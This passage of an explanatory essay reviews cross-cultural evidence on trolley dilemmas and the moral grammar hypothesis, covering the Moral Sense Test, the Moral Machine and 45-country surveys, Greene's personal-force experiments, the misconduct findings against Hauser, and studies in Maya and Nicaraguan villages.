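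The result also fits the pattern of differences that double effect predicts better than it fits the verdicts. Under Mikhail's formal model, Ned's act is forbidden, yet a majority accepted it. May similarly objects that double effect should presumably produce about the same gap between the two cases in each pair, and it plainly doesn't. A moral grammarian could reasonably answer that people follow several rules, and that Frank breaks more of them than Ned does. But then double effect accounts for only a small part of the contrast between the switch and the push.

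### Who took the test

The researchers checked whether the same differences appeared within groups defined by gender, age, education, religion, ethnicity, nationality and exposure to moral philosophy. They calculated how large a group had to be for a 95% chance of detecting a difference as big as the one in the whole sample. For the Denise and Frank cases, 22 people were enough. All 33 groups of at least that size accepted turning the train more readily than pushing the man, and so did three smaller groups.

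The groups were more willing to accept turning the train than the push, even where their rates of acceptance differed. Among the 18 American Indian and Alaskan Native participants, 40% accepted turning the train, less than half the share in the whole sample, and 7% accepted the push. These percentages are very uncertain because the group was so small.

The published table contains apparent misprints. It gives the share who accepted the push as 0.90 for both men and Muslims. The figure for men can't be right, because 13% of women and 11% of the whole sample accepted the push; 0.09 would fit. It would also fit the row for the 20 Muslims. If seven of nine accepted turning the train and one of eleven accepted the push, the shares would be 0.78 and 0.09, and a significance test would give the printed value of 0.001. The table also lists 9,183 white participants in a sample of 2,646.

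The sample provides little evidence about culture. Americans made up 84% of those who judged Denise or Frank. Another 31 participants came from Brazil and 24 from India, and all of them read English and used the internet in 2003. The 36 groups also overlap, since a Catholic woman in her forties with a master's degree belongs to at least four of them. The evidence is even weaker for Ned and Oscar, because detecting such a small difference required 391 people per group, or 224 under a looser standard. All 16 groups that were large enough showed the difference, but none was a national or ethnic group, because too few participants were from outside the United States or were not white. The comparison that isolates double effect was therefore not tested across countries in this study. Later surveys, including one of 42 countries, had broader samples.

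Hauser and colleagues concluded that background, including exposure to moral philosophy, played a surprisingly small role, but their own figures give some reason to doubt this. Among participants with no formal exposure to moral philosophy, 57% accepted Ned's act and 70% accepted Oscar's, a gap of 13 points. Among those with exposure, 53% and 78% did, a gap of 25 points. If roughly equal numbers judged each case, a difference that large between the two gaps would occur by chance less than 1% of the time. The researchers found no effect of philosophy on how many people judged Ned and Oscar differently in one sitting, but only 5.8% did so, which left little to compare. Philosophy courses may teach people to care about the means/side-effect distinction, or people who already care about it may be more likely to take the courses.

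### Judgments without reasons

If people reason consciously from a principle, they should be able to cite it. To test this, the researchers checked whether 597 people who had accepted Denise's act and rejected Frank's could explain the contrast in writing. They used an extremely lenient standard, under which an explanation was sufficient if it identified any factual difference between the stories and claimed that the judgment was based on it. That difference could have been as simple as Denise being a woman.

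The researchers set aside 267 explanations that were blank or relied on added assumptions, such as that a man's body could not stop a train. Of the remaining 330, 70% were insufficient. Some people wrote that they had followed a gut feeling. Others justified turning the train by counting lives and condemned the push because killing is wrong, without noticing that applying either reason to both cases would lead to the same verdict in each. Those who had read moral philosophy did better, but only 41% of them gave a sufficient explanation, compared with 27% of the rest.

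These figures depend on excluding nearly half the explanations. If all 267 excluded explanations had counted as sufficient, the success rate would have been 61%, and if none had, it would have been 17%. Some exclusions are debatable. A participant who doubted that a man could stop a train may have been giving their true reason for rejecting the push, even though the story ruled that doubt out.

Ned and Oscar were harder to study because so few people judged them differently in one session. So the researchers wrote to people who had seen only one of the two stories and had either rejected Ned's act or accepted Oscar's, and asked them to judge the other an average of 20 weeks later. Of the 207 who replied, 68 accepted Oscar's act and rejected Ned's. The researchers removed every explanation that either of two coders thought relied on added assumptions. Of the 23 that remained, 20 were insufficient.

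Even among people who had already given one of the two answers that double effect predicts, only a third gave the other. Even that may be too high an estimate of how many people draw the distinction. The way the researchers chose these people ruled out the opposite combination, accepting Ned's act and rejecting Oscar's. A person who had simply changed her mind about such sacrifices over 20 weeks would have looked like a follower of double effect, and would naturally have had trouble explaining the difference.

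### Three principles of harm

Cushman, Young and Hauser (2006), in *The Role of Conscious Reasoning and Intuition in Moral Judgment*, used the same website to compare three principles. The first is that harm caused by acting is worse than harm caused by not acting, the second is that harm used as a means is worse than harm as a side effect, and the third is that harm involving physical contact with the victim is worse than harm without it. The first is omission bias stated as a principle. Physical contact is similar to personal force but not identical, since a man who shoves someone with a pole uses personal force without touching him.

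Each of the 332 participants rated 30 dilemmas on a scale from 1 (forbidden) through 4 (permissible) to 7 (obligatory). The dilemmas formed 18 pairs, six for each principle. In one dilemma, Evan pulls a lever that drops a man off a footbridge, and the man's body slows a runaway boxcar that would have hit five people. Three variations each change one feature. Jeff lets the man fall by not pulling a lever, Frank pushes him by hand, and Dennis pulls a lever that diverts the boxcar and, as a side effect, drops the man onto the other track.

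Participants rated the supposedly worse act lower in all 18 pairs, and the difference was statistically significant in 17. They gave sufficient explanations for 81% of the action pairs they justified, but only 60% of the contact pairs and 32% of the means pairs. For the means pairs, they often said they could not explain their answers or denied any moral difference between the two cases. For the contact pairs, many identified the principle but rejected it, and one participant admitted to having been fooled because pulling a line had seemed passive compared with pushing a man.

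Cushman and colleagues concluded that moral judgment relies on more than one system, in contrast to Mikhail's proposal of a single mechanism resembling the one that analyses sentences. Yet a single mechanism might use all three distinctions even if some are easier to put into words than others. Most people can easily describe the difference between doing something and letting it happen. The difference between a means and a side effect is less familiar, and people have to work out an agent's plan to see it. The researchers used "principle" for any factor that reliably changed judgments, without assuming anything about the mechanism behind it.

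Arutyunova, Alexandrov and colleagues (2013), in *Moral Judgments in Russian Culture*, gave the same dilemmas to 303 people in Russian. They had a second translator translate the Russian text back into English to check that the meaning was preserved. The table compares the two samples. The average gap is the mean difference in rating across the six pairs for each principle, in points on the seven-point scale.

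| Worse act | Significant pairs, English | Average gap, English | Significant pairs, Russian | Average gap, Russian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acting (not omitting) | 6 of 6 | 0.89 | 4 of 6 | 0.64 |
| Harm as a means | 6 of 6 | 0.46 | 6 of 6 | 0.61 |
| Harm by contact | 5 of 6 | 0.47 | 6 of 6 | 0.51 |

Both Russian exceptions compared acting with not acting, the distinction that also varied most in later work outside industrial societies. Russian participants used the ends of the scale less than English speakers did, and when they used them, they chose "forbidden" more often and "obligatory" less often. Arutyunova and colleagues linked these differences to Russia's more collectivist culture and its tolerance of contradiction. But the Russian volunteers were on average ten years younger, and 74% of them were women, compared with 42% of the English speakers, so culture is only one possible explanation.

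The two samples agreed on the direction of their judgments and, for the means and contact pairs, on which stories produced the largest differences. When the six means pairs are ranked by the size of the difference, the Russian and English rankings have a correlation of 0.94, and the contact rankings are similarly close. For the action pairs the correlation was only 0.55. Agreement on this ranking is better evidence of shared structure than similar averages would be. The variation between stories is a problem for double effect as an explanation. Among Russians, treating harm as a means lowered ratings by 1.29 points in a story about a fire and 0.25 in one about chemicals, and the principle alone does not explain why one difference should be five times the other.

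One weakness of this method is that the same person saw both stories in a pair. May notes that participants might then guess which feature interests the researchers and answer accordingly. The first answers in the 2007 study avoid that problem but reveal less about individuals.

### How strong is the means/side-effect distinction?

Other researchers could not always reproduce the gap between Ned and Oscar. Feltz and May (2017), in *The Means/Side-Effect Distinction in Moral Cognition*, cite two attempts with similar cases, in which 89% and 77% of participants accepted both acts. They then combined 101 studies with a total of 24,058 participants. Because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect, they also asked colleagues for unpublished results. They found no sign that missing studies had distorted the combined results.

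People judged harm as a means more harshly than harm as a side effect, and the difference was much larger when the agent touched the victim in the means case. When the same participants rated both kinds of case, the difference was 0.71 standard deviations with contact and 0.24 without, compared with 0.99 and 0.41 when different participants rated them. In studies that asked for a yes or no, the odds of accepting the side-effect case were about twice those of accepting the means case when nobody touched the victim, similar to the result for Ned and Oscar.

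Feltz and May describe several ways to read this. On the sceptical reading, people have an alarm that responds to typical violence, and the distinction doesn't itself affect their judgments. They doubt this because a small effect remained without contact, and because some studies found one in stories about damaged property or lost money. Another possibility is that contact merely helps people notice that the agent is using someone. A third is that some people draw the distinction sharply and others not at all. If half the population had an effect of one standard deviation and the other half had none, the average would be about 0.5, close to what the studies found.

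The comparison between studies cannot show whether contact makes people more sensitive to harm used as a means. In the studies with contact, the agent usually touches the victim in the means case but not in the side-effect case, so contact could widen the gap just by making the means case seem worse. The meta-analysis does establish that the means/side-effect distinction has a real but modest influence of its own. Anyone who treats the distinction as the main rule behind trolley judgments has to explain why so much of the difference disappears without physical contact.

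### Does an unstated rule have to be innate?

People can learn rules that nobody has stated to them, so being unable to state a rule does not show that it is innate. The figures for omission bias (81%), the contact principle (60%) and the means principle (32%) measure how well adults can put each distinction into words, which depends partly on what they have read and discussed. In the 2007 study, exposure to moral philosophy raised the share of sufficient explanations by 14 points, presumably without changing anyone's innate endowment. The figures therefore do not show that the means principle is the most innate of the three, the contact principle less so and omission bias the least.

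Arutyunova and colleagues make the same point about agreement between cultures. Children everywhere share many early experiences, so people might learn to associate the same acts with the same outcomes and reach similar judgments. Hauser and colleagues concluded only that people may use the principle of double effect in moral judgments without being able to detect it by introspection. Their data count against Kohlberg's assumption that people judge by the principles they cite, but have no bearing on where the principles people actually use come from.

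### The misconduct findings against Hauser

Hauser co-wrote the 2006, 2007 and 2013 papers. In August 2010, Harvard confirmed that it had found him guilty of scientific misconduct. In a letter included in Harvard Magazine's *FAS dean details Hauser scientific misconduct* (2010), the dean, Michael Smith, held him solely responsible for eight instances. Three involved published papers on non-human primates. The other five involved studies, which Smith did not name, that either had not led to publications or were corrected before publication.

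The US Office of Research Integrity, which oversees research with federal health funding, published its own conclusions in the Federal Register's *Findings of Research Misconduct* (2012). All six findings concerned experiments on non-human primates. Hauser had published fabricated data in a 2002 paper, which he later retracted, on whether tamarin monkeys could learn patterns of syllables. He had also falsified the coding of monkeys' responses in unpublished experiments and misdescribed his methods or results in other work. He neither admitted nor denied misconduct, but agreed to three years of supervision for any research with this funding.

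Neither document mentions the Moral Sense Test or any study of human moral judgment, but this doesn't clear those studies. The federal office examined only work with federal health funding, and a Guggenheim award had paid for the 2007 study. Retraction Watch's *“Misrepresentation,” “reckless disregard for basic scientific standards”* summarizes Harvard's internal report, which describes Hauser dismissing his own staff's questions about results. That is a reason for caution about anything from his laboratory.

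Two facts make the trolley results more secure. Much of the misconduct concerned how Hauser had scored the behaviour of animals, but here participants entered their own judgments on the website, and Young and Cushman, not Hauser, coded the explanations in 2007. More importantly, other researchers have reproduced the main result. In *Many Labs 2*, Klein, Vianello and colleagues (2018) repeated published psychology experiments with many different samples. According to *Ok Google*, a paper on collecting data through voice assistants, they again found that people accept turning the train more readily than pushing the man, both in the United States and internationally.

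## Two trolley surveys of more than forty countries

Many Labs 2 also presented Loop, in 19 countries. In 11 of them, participants accepted the sacrifice significantly more often in Switch than in Loop. In six others the difference had the same direction but could easily have been chance, and in two it ran the other way. Switch and Loop are hard to compare in small samples, and the unclear results came from the smaller ones, with a median of 59 people per case in the six countries and 39 in the two, compared with 149 in the eleven. Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) report these figures in *Universals and variations in moral decisions made in 42 countries*, alongside their own much larger survey of 70,000 participants.

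### The same order in 42 countries

The researchers collected answers on Moral Machine, a website they created mainly to ask about self-driving cars. From June 2017 the site also had a "Classic" mode with Switch, Loop and Footbridge, which visitors saw in random order. Two pictures side by side showed what would happen if a man in blue acted and if he did nothing, and visitors chose what he should do. The text was available in ten languages. The researchers worked out each visitor's country from their IP address, and kept only people who answered all three cases, in countries with at least 200 such people.

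By March 2019, 42 countries qualified. In every one, people accepted the sacrifice most often in Switch (81% on average across countries), less often in Loop (72%) and least often in Footbridge (51%). A sample of 200 is too small to measure a small gap precisely, but the agreement between countries is still evidence of one. If people in some country saw no difference between Switch and Loop, chance would put Loop ahead about half the time. Loop was ahead in none of the 42, so people must distinguish the two cases in all or nearly all of these countries.

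The principle of double effect alone does not explain this order very well. Under Mikhail's model, the sacrifice is impermissible in both Loop and Footbridge, yet acceptance fell by 21 points between those two cases and by only 9 between Switch and Loop. Personal force may explain the larger drop, although Footbridge also differs from Loop in exposing the man to a new threat. Agreeing with the model on all three cases means accepting Switch and rejecting the other two. Since 72% of respondents in the average country accepted Loop, at most 28% can have judged all three cases that way.

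Half the respondents would push the man, which is surprising because only 11% of volunteers on the Moral Sense Test accepted the push. Awad and colleagues point to research that found growing acceptance of such sacrifices over recent decades, reaching about 45 to 60% among people born after 1990. They add that the make-up of their sample could also explain the difference. The wording of the question probably doesn't explain it, because anyone who thinks someone should push the man ought also to think that doing so is permissible.

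The sample was far from representative. Visitors found the site because it had gone viral, and about 20,000 of them filled in a survey about themselves. Of these, 75% were men, 75% were under 32 and 73% had a college education. They leaned left politically, and most were not very religious. Of the 42 countries, 24 are in Europe and none is in Africa. Arabic was one of the ten languages, but no Arab country had enough respondents to qualify.

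These biases cast more doubt on the levels of approval than on the order of the cases. They could have produced the order only if young, educated internet users rank the cases differently from other people in their countries, and in the same way everywhere. That is possible, since many of them may have seen trolley problems in class or online.

### How large is the gap between Switch and Loop?

To compare two percentages, Awad and colleagues used a measure called Cohen's h. The usual formula, for two proportions p₁ and p₂, is:

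h = 2 × arcsin(√p₁) − 2 × arcsin(√p₂)

The published h is about 0.10 for the difference between Switch and Loop, and about twice that for the difference between Loop and Footbridge. But putting the country averages into the formula gives 0.21 (2.24 − 2.03) for the first difference and 0.44 for the second, both about double the published values.

The published calculation may have left out the 2s in the formula, which would give 0.11 and 0.22. Simply subtracting the proportions would also fit, because it gives 0.09 and 0.21. The gap may also be smaller in the countries with the most respondents, since the estimates approached 0.10 as samples grew. None of these explanations changes the order of the cases, and even 0.21 is a small effect by the usual rule of thumb.

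How much the gaps vary between countries matters more for the moral grammar hypothesis. Chance alone should make estimates vary less among countries with larger samples. The gap between Switch and Loop followed this pattern, so its true size may be similar everywhere. The gap between Loop and Footbridge varied more among countries with large samples, which chance does not explain. Awad and colleagues conclude that culture strongly influences responses to Footbridge. The countries rank the scenarios in the same order, but the gap between turning the trolley and pushing the man depends on where people live.

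### Levels and relational mobility

Acceptance of sacrifice also varied between countries. People in the United States accepted far more sacrifices than people in China or Japan, as earlier surveys had found. But the United States is among the most accepting Western countries, and China and Japan are among the least accepting Eastern ones, so comparing only these countries exaggerates the difference between East and West.

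Awad and colleagues tried to explain the levels of acceptance by relational mobility, which is how easily people in a society can form new relationships. Where it is low, people keep the same friends and partners for life and have few chances to replace them. Across the 23 countries with estimates of relational mobility, its correlation with acceptance of the sacrifice was 0.67 for Switch, 0.56 for Loop and 0.64 for Footbridge, where 1 would be a perfect correlation. The relationship remained after the researchers adjusted for individualism, national income and religiosity.

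Their explanation starts from experiments in which people who endorsed such sacrifices seemed less trustworthy and were less likely to be chosen as partners. In societies with low relational mobility, where new friends are hard to find, people have more to lose by alienating old ones. They may therefore avoid expressing an unpopular opinion, or may never come to hold it. The second possibility matters here because the survey website was anonymous, so visitors had nobody to offend.

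The researchers acknowledge that one could have predicted the opposite. Where partners are easy to replace, people have to compete for them and so might take more care to look trustworthy. The experiments on trustworthiness also took place in Western societies with high relational mobility, so nobody had shown that people elsewhere lose friends by endorsing a sacrifice. The correlation depended mostly on the Asian countries, where it reached 0.95 for Switch. The published significance levels imply that there were only six Asian countries. With so few, many other traits could correlate with the same ranking by chance.

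Relational mobility correlated about equally with acceptance of the sacrifice in all three cases. It could therefore explain why people in some countries are more reluctant to sacrifice anyone, but not why people in every country prefer turning the trolley to pushing the man.

### Greene's dual-process theory

The main rival to moral grammar as an explanation of that preference is Joshua Greene's dual-process theory. It holds that a fast, automatic emotional reaction against certain kinds of harm competes with slower, deliberate reasoning about harms and benefits to produce a moral judgment. The thought of pushing a man to his death sets off a strong emotional reaction, so most people reject the push even though it would save more lives. The reaction to throwing a switch is much weaker, and most people go by the number of lives.

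The strong version of moral grammar predicts that people with damaged emotional circuits will make normal moral judgments. But in 2007, Michael Koenigs and colleagues reported that damage to the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, made people more willing to approve of sacrifices for the greater good. Some other studies found that people under time pressure approved of fewer sacrifices, as expected if approval takes deliberate thought. A moral grammarian could attribute both results to performance, but would need independent evidence that competence was intact.

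The theory also has to specify what sets off the emotional reaction. *Solving the Trolley Problem* (Greene, 2016) reprints 2009 experiments on this question by Greene and five colleagues, including Cushman. They asked people in public places in New York and Boston to rate one version of Footbridge each, from 1 to 9. Average approval was 3.89 when the agent pushed the man by hand and 4.15 when he used a pole. It was 5.14 when he dropped the man through a trap door using a switch beside him, and 5.02 when the switch was far away. Neither touch nor distance made a significant difference, but personal force, which the agent used in the hand and pole versions, lowered approval by about a point. The researchers concluded that the effect Cushman and colleagues had attributed to physical contact in their 2006 study was really due to personal force.

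They then varied both personal force and whether the harm was a means or a side effect. In two new stories, the agent has to cross a narrow footbridge to reach a switch that will save five people, and a man is standing in the way. In one story, the agent knocks him off by accident while running past, so the harm is a side effect. In the other, the agent has to push him out of the way, so the push is a means. They compared these stories with Loop and with a variation in which a weight behind the man stops the trolley. The story with the necessary push got an average rating of 4.98. The other three got between 5.85 and 6.25, with no significant differences between them.

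Personal force and the role of the harm therefore interacted. Here, using harm as a means lowered approval only when the agent also used personal force. When the team reanalysed the dilemmas from the 2006 study, the interaction was less extreme. On that study's seven-point scale, ratings were lower for harm as a means than for harm as a side effect, by 1.61 points with personal force and 0.67 points without it. The second result agrees with Feltz and May's later meta-analysis.

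Greene and his colleagues proposed that the mind checks plans for bodily action and rejects those that achieve a goal by harming someone with the agent's own muscles. Mikhail's model instead describes the same actions in legal terms such as battery and gives muscular force no special role. Greene's proposal also implies that people's judgments follow an operative principle that few would defend. As Greene points out, if a friend phoned from the tracks for moral advice, nobody would say that it depends on whether he has to push someone.

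Greene calls the theory only an approximation. In both Loop and the trap-door cases, the agent uses the man as a means without personal force, yet Loop received a rating close to 6 and the trap-door cases received ratings close to 5. People also dislike the idea of firing a fake gun at someone, although pulling a trigger, like flipping a switch, involves no personal force.

A yes or no to a sacrifice also does not show what the person cares about. In *Beyond Trolleyology*, Gawronski and Ng (2024) give the example of people with high levels of psychopathy, who accept more sacrifices than others. They probably don't care more about the five, but they may care less about harming the one. Someone who rejects the sacrifice could be respecting the rule against killing or could just prefer to do nothing. Suppose the man on the footbridge is already falling in front of the trolley, and a bystander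 could save him by grabbing his arm. Someone who objects to the original push because it harms the man should want to grab him, whereas someone who simply prefers inaction would let him fall.

Gawronski and Ng reanalysed answers from 702 people in Poland who had judged Switch, Footbridge and a set of other dilemmas that separates concern for consequences, respect for norms against harm and a preference for inaction. Concern for consequences was more closely related to answers in Switch, and respect for norms to answers in Footbridge. A preference for inaction was significantly related only to answers in Footbridge. This fits Greene's view that people approach the two cases differently, but the measures do not show whether emotion or deliberation produced the answers. International surveys are also ambiguous, since low approval of sacrificing one person to save more could come from any of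 the three tendencies.

### Greene's experiments in 45 countries

Bago, Kovacs and colleagues (2022) repeated Greene's experiments in 45 countries for *Situational factors shape moral judgements in the trolley dilemma*. A journal reviewed and accepted their plan before they began, so they could not choose a main analysis to suit the results. They collected complete answers from 27,502 people through 140 laboratories. Each person rated a trolley dilemma from 1 to 9, and then a dilemma with the same structure in which a speedboat can save drowning swimmers only if a passenger goes overboard. The researchers sorted the countries into Eastern, Southern and Western clusters taken from earlier research on moral preferences.

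The researchers had planned to exclude anyone who already knew this kind of dilemma, found the material confusing, answered carelessly, had technical problems or was not a native speaker of the survey's language. These rules removed 80.6% of the participants. More than half already knew such dilemmas. Confusion was about twice as common in the Eastern cluster (19%) as in the Western one (9%), which suggests that stories written for Americans were not equally clear everywhere. The researchers also ran the analysis with the people who knew such dilemmas included, and again with no exclusions.

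To isolate personal force, they compared using a pole to push the man off the footbridge with using a switch to drop him. He is a means in both cases. They then tested the interaction between personal force and harming someone as a means, using Switch, Loop, Footbridge and the story in which the agent knocks a man off by accident. The table gives the results for the trolley dilemmas in points on the nine-point scale. The "extra drop" is how much more personal force lowered approval when the harm was a means than when it was a side effect.

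| Cluster | Drop from personal force | Extra drop, main sample | Extra drop, with people who knew such dilemmas |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eastern | 0.85 | −0.11 (inconclusive) | 0.85 (inconclusive) |
| Southern | 1.10 | 1.00 (inconclusive) | 1.39 (strong evidence) |
| Western | 0.59 | 1.23 (strong evidence) | 1.17 (strong evidence) |

The researchers measured the evidence with a Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit two hypotheses. They called the evidence strong if the data were more than ten times as likely with an effect as without one. A factor below one tenth would have been strong evidence against an effect, and they treated anything in between as inconclusive. They found strong evidence for an effect of personal force in all three clusters, in both the trolley and speedboat dilemmas.

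The evidence for the interaction was consistently strong only in the Western cluster. In the Southern cluster, the factor was 9.4, just below the threshold, but rose well above it when the researchers included participants already familiar with such dilemmas. In the Eastern cluster, the researchers found strong evidence only when they excluded no participants. In the speedboat dilemma, the interaction appeared only in the Western cluster, whichever exclusions they used.

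The samples were too small for these gaps to show that people outside the West lack the interaction. Bago and colleagues had calculated that they needed 1,800 people in each of the four conditions, or 7,200 per cluster. After exclusions, they had 690 in the Southern cluster and 323 in the Eastern one. They had also expected both factors to matter more in collectivist cultures, where people may feel guilt and shame more strongly, but found no strong evidence of this.

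Bago and colleagues' design also differs from Greene's in a way that may have enlarged the interaction. For harm that combines personal force and means, they used Footbridge, in which the agent uses the victim's body to stop the trolley. Greene's team had used a story in which the victim blocks the way to the switch and the agent only needs him out of the way. Greene's team had suspected that this difference makes pushing a man off a footbridge look worse.

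The researchers also report that using harm as a means had a strong effect in every cluster, about 1 point in the Eastern cluster and 1.5 points in the other two. They measured this by comparing Switch with a case in which the agent uses a switch to drop a man from the footbridge. These cases differ in more than the role of the harm, because the agent puts the man in the trolley's path only in the second. Comparing Switch with Loop, which they also presented, would have isolated double effect better.

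### From a shared order to a shared cause

All 42 countries shared the same order, and Awad and colleagues inferred that basic cognitive processes explain it better than cultural norms do. Bago and colleagues drew a similar but more cautious conclusion about personal force, which they called universal only for the cultures they had tested. The inference assumes that norms differ between societies, so a pattern found in all of them probably has another source. Jiang and Harvey (2025), in *Cross-cultural differences in resolving sacrificial dilemmas*, object that Awad and colleagues offered no evidence for this step. The objection is fair because the survey measured only people's choices, not the norms around them or the mental processes behind the choices.

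Norms can also be universal. Awad and colleagues note that every culture prohibits some kinds of homicide. A norm against pushing people into danger could have arisen separately in each society or spread between them.

Basic cognition need not mean innate moral principles either. Greene thinks the most promising account is one that Fiery Cushman and Molly Crockett proposed in 2013. On this account, people learn to feel bad about types of action that have usually had bad results, and the feeling persists even when they know the result will be good this time. Pushing someone off a high place is dangerous in every country, so people everywhere could learn the same reaction, much as Arutyunova and colleagues suggested.

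Jiang and Harvey's experiments provide some evidence about norms. They gave 94 English and 94 Chinese participants versions of Switch and Footbridge in their own languages. For each case, participants estimated how many people out of 100 would find the sacrifice morally acceptable, and then how likely they themselves would be to carry it out. Both groups gave higher answers for Switch than for Footbridge, and the difference did not vary significantly between the two questions. So both groups expected others to object more to the push in Footbridge. This is consistent with both societies having a norm that treats Switch as more acceptable, although participants may also have assumed that others shared their own reaction.

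The Chinese and English participants gave similar estimates of what others would accept, but the Chinese participants were less willing to act. Jiang and Harvey suggest that the Chinese participants gave more weight to the people who would disapprove, which resembles Awad and colleagues' explanation of low acceptance of the sacrifice in societies with low relational mobility. The Chinese participants gave lower answers than the English participants in Switch but not significantly lower in Footbridge, so the gap between the two cases was smaller among them. Jiang and Harvey think that worry about blame may make even Switch emotional for many Chinese people, but they did not measure emotion.

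They also make a leap like the one they criticize when they infer from differences in level between East and West that cultural norms set the level. Samples from two countries can differ in ways other than their cultural norms. In their experiments, the Chinese participants averaged 27 years old and the English participants 40, and about two thirds of the Chinese sample were women, compared with half of the English one.

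In half of the stories, the train would severely injure the people it hit, with no lasting consequences, instead of killing them. This made no detectable difference in either country. Jiang and Harvey had expected deaths to arouse more emotion and so make people more reluctant to act. They cite other researchers' argument that moral grammar predicts no difference, because it forbids battery as well as homicide. But someone who only counts victims would also answer the same way in both versions, since the choice is always between five people and one.

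A shared order could even have a non-moral cause. Turning the trolley in Switch saves the five whatever happens to the one, but the plans in Loop and Footbridge work only if a human body stops a trolley, and people in any country might doubt that it would. In Greene's experiments, participants who expected the plan to turn out worse than the story described also gave lower ratings, though they may have come up with the doubt afterwards to justify their answer. Personal force still had an effect after the researchers adjusted for these expectations. Awad and colleagues' three questions did not measure such doubts, and the doubts could account for part of the nine-point gap between Switch and Loop.

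Bago and colleagues' data help to rule out one cultural explanation for the effect of personal force. Courses and popular media have spread trolley problems around the world, so people in different countries might have learned the same answers from the same sources. But the effect persisted when the researchers excluded everyone who knew such dilemmas. The evidence on the interaction is less clear. In the Southern cluster, its standardized effect nearly doubled when people who knew such dilemmas were included. Knowing the dilemmas may have changed their answers, or they may have differed in some other way, such as education.

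Neither survey could show whether the order also holds in small-scale societies, because both reached mainly young, educated people with internet access.

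## Trolley cases in small-scale societies

In small-scale societies, people live in small communities, know most of their neighbours and produce much of their own food. By 2021, researchers had presented trolley-type dilemmas to people in three such societies: Maya villagers in Mexico, the Yali of Papua in Indonesia, and residents of a Mayangna and Miskito village in Nicaragua. People there are less likely than visitors to a viral website to have seen trolley problems before. The researchers had to translate the stories into local languages, and some also replaced the trolley with a more familiar danger.

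### Maya villagers and harm by omission

Linda Abarbanell and Marc Hauser published the Mexican study in 2010. In *The Seeds of Humanity*, Hauser (2008) describes how they translated dilemmas into Tseltal, a Mayan language, and then back into English to check the translation. Tseltal has no words for "forbidden" and "permissible", so the villagers rated each act from very bad to very good. These ratings don't quite measure permissibility, because someone can think an act very bad and still permissible as the lesser evil.

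The villagers rated harm used as a means worse than harm as a side effect, as volunteers on the Moral Sense Test had done. But they showed no omission bias. Abarbanell and Hauser then gave a new group of villagers further dilemmas, choosing ones in which other people, including more educated Maya living in a city, had judged acting to be worse than not acting. The new group saw no difference either, so the choice of dilemmas probably doesn't explain the result.

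When the researchers asked how far each agent had caused the harm, the villagers saw those who acted as more of a cause than those who let it happen, but they did not think this made acting any worse. This complicates Cushman and Young's finding that acting seems worse mainly because people see the agent as more of a cause.

According to The Psychologist, a magazine of the British Psychological Society, the researchers thought the villagers' closely intertwined relationships and obligations were probably the explanation. A 1996 study by Jonathan Haidt and Jonathan Baron had found an omission bias when participants judged strangers but not when they judged friends. Villagers who know nearly everyone they meet may picture the people in a story as neighbours. The city Maya fit this explanation, but they also had more schooling, which could explain the difference instead.

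*Small-scale utilitarianism* (Winking and Koster, 2021) describes the result for harm as a means as a combined "contact/means bias", which leaves open how much of it came from physical contact. Winking and Koster followed the same procedure in Nicaragua and worked independently of Hauser, which is useful given the misconduct findings against him.

### A cattle stampede in Nicaragua

Winking and Koster worked in a village of about 350 people who grow crops and keep livestock, including cows. They used the trolley stories and also versions with a cattle stampede. In the gate story, a man can push a gate closed to divert the cattle from five men towards one. In the push story, he can shove someone sitting on a fence into a gap in it, which kills the person but stops the cattle before they reach the five.

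In 2018, the researchers asked 95 adults, about three quarters of those in the village, whether they would act in a randomly chosen story. Some answered a second story on another day. In 2019, they asked 120 adults to rate what the man in each story did, from 1 (very bad) to 5 (very good). Each person heard only one version of each pair. The counts in the table were calculated from the published percentages.

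| Story | Would act, 2018 | Average rating, 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Trolley, switch | 29 of 31 (94%) | 3.70 |
| Trolley, push | 25 of 32 (78%) | 3.64 |
| Stampede, gate | 31 of 33 (94%) | 3.68 |
| Stampede, push | 18 of 29 (62%) | 3.44 |

In the 2018 stampede stories, people were clearly less willing to push the man than to close the gate. A gap that large would arise by chance only about three times in a thousand, but its size is very uncertain: the 95% confidence interval, calculated from the counts, is about 11 to 50 percentage points. The trolley gap was 15 points and could easily be due to chance, but the data are also compatible with a gap of 30 points, the average across countries in the survey by Awad and colleagues. Winking and Koster calculated that, with groups of this size, they had only about a 73% chance of detecting a gap that big.

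People's answers were also unstable. Among the 47 people interviewed twice, the share who would not act rose from 8.5% to 27.7%, a change larger than the difference in answers between the two trolley stories. The researchers did not know why, but suggested that questions from an unrelated study in the same interviews might have contributed.

The 2019 ratings showed the same order, but neither gap was statistically significant. The push lowered ratings by 0.06 standard deviations in the trolley stories and 0.24 in the stampede stories. Small samples are unlikely to explain these results. With about 60 people per story, the researchers would almost certainly have detected an effect of 0.99, the average that Feltz and May found for cases with contact when different participants rated each version. Either these villagers object to pushing less than most people do, or the rating scale didn't capture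 some of their objection, since someone who would refuse to push a man himself might still call another person's decision to do it good.

The villagers probably judge the push to be somewhat worse, but this is not evidence for the principle of double effect. Without a version of Loop, the researchers could not separate the effect of whether the harm was a means or a side effect from the effect of personal force.

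To test for omission bias, Winking and Koster used a speeding truck and another stampede. In one truck story, a bystander says nothing as a man walks into the truck's path, which saves five pedestrians. In the other, the bystander calls a man over from across the road, into the truck's path. Average ratings were 3.51 for keeping silent and 3.58 for calling. In the matching stampede stories, they were 3.53 and 3.68. Both differences are tiny and in the opposite direction from omission bias. The samples were large enough to make a medium-sized bias unlikely, though not a small one.

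The wording used in the interviews may have weakened any bias. The research assistant was trained to say that one person "would die" and five "would not die" when he answered participants' questions, and to avoid "killed" and "saved". This kept him from hinting at an answer, but it also played down the difference between killing someone and letting someone die.

The villagers accepted sacrifices unusually often. In 2018, they accepted the switch and the gate more often than people in any of the 42 countries accepted Switch. They also accepted the two pushes more often than people in any of those countries accepted Footbridge, except that people in Vietnam accepted Footbridge slightly more often than the villagers accepted the stampede push. Like the Maya, the villagers rated harmful acts and omissions equally, but the Maya rated both as bad and the villagers rated both as good.

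Many villagers explained their ratings without being asked. For 40% of the ratings, they cited the number of lives saved, while both coders identified an appeal to a rule or right in only 1%. Some mentioned consequences that philosophers leave out of trolley problems. Five deaths would mean more graves to dig and more children without fathers, and one person pointed out that there are already few Mayangna.

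But the villagers considered more than the number of lives. In a later discussion, three men and a woman agreed that one should always save the larger group, even two people instead of one, but then agreed that they would not close the gate if the person on the other side were a woman. Mikhail's deontic rules do not make this distinction.

### Why the Yali refuse

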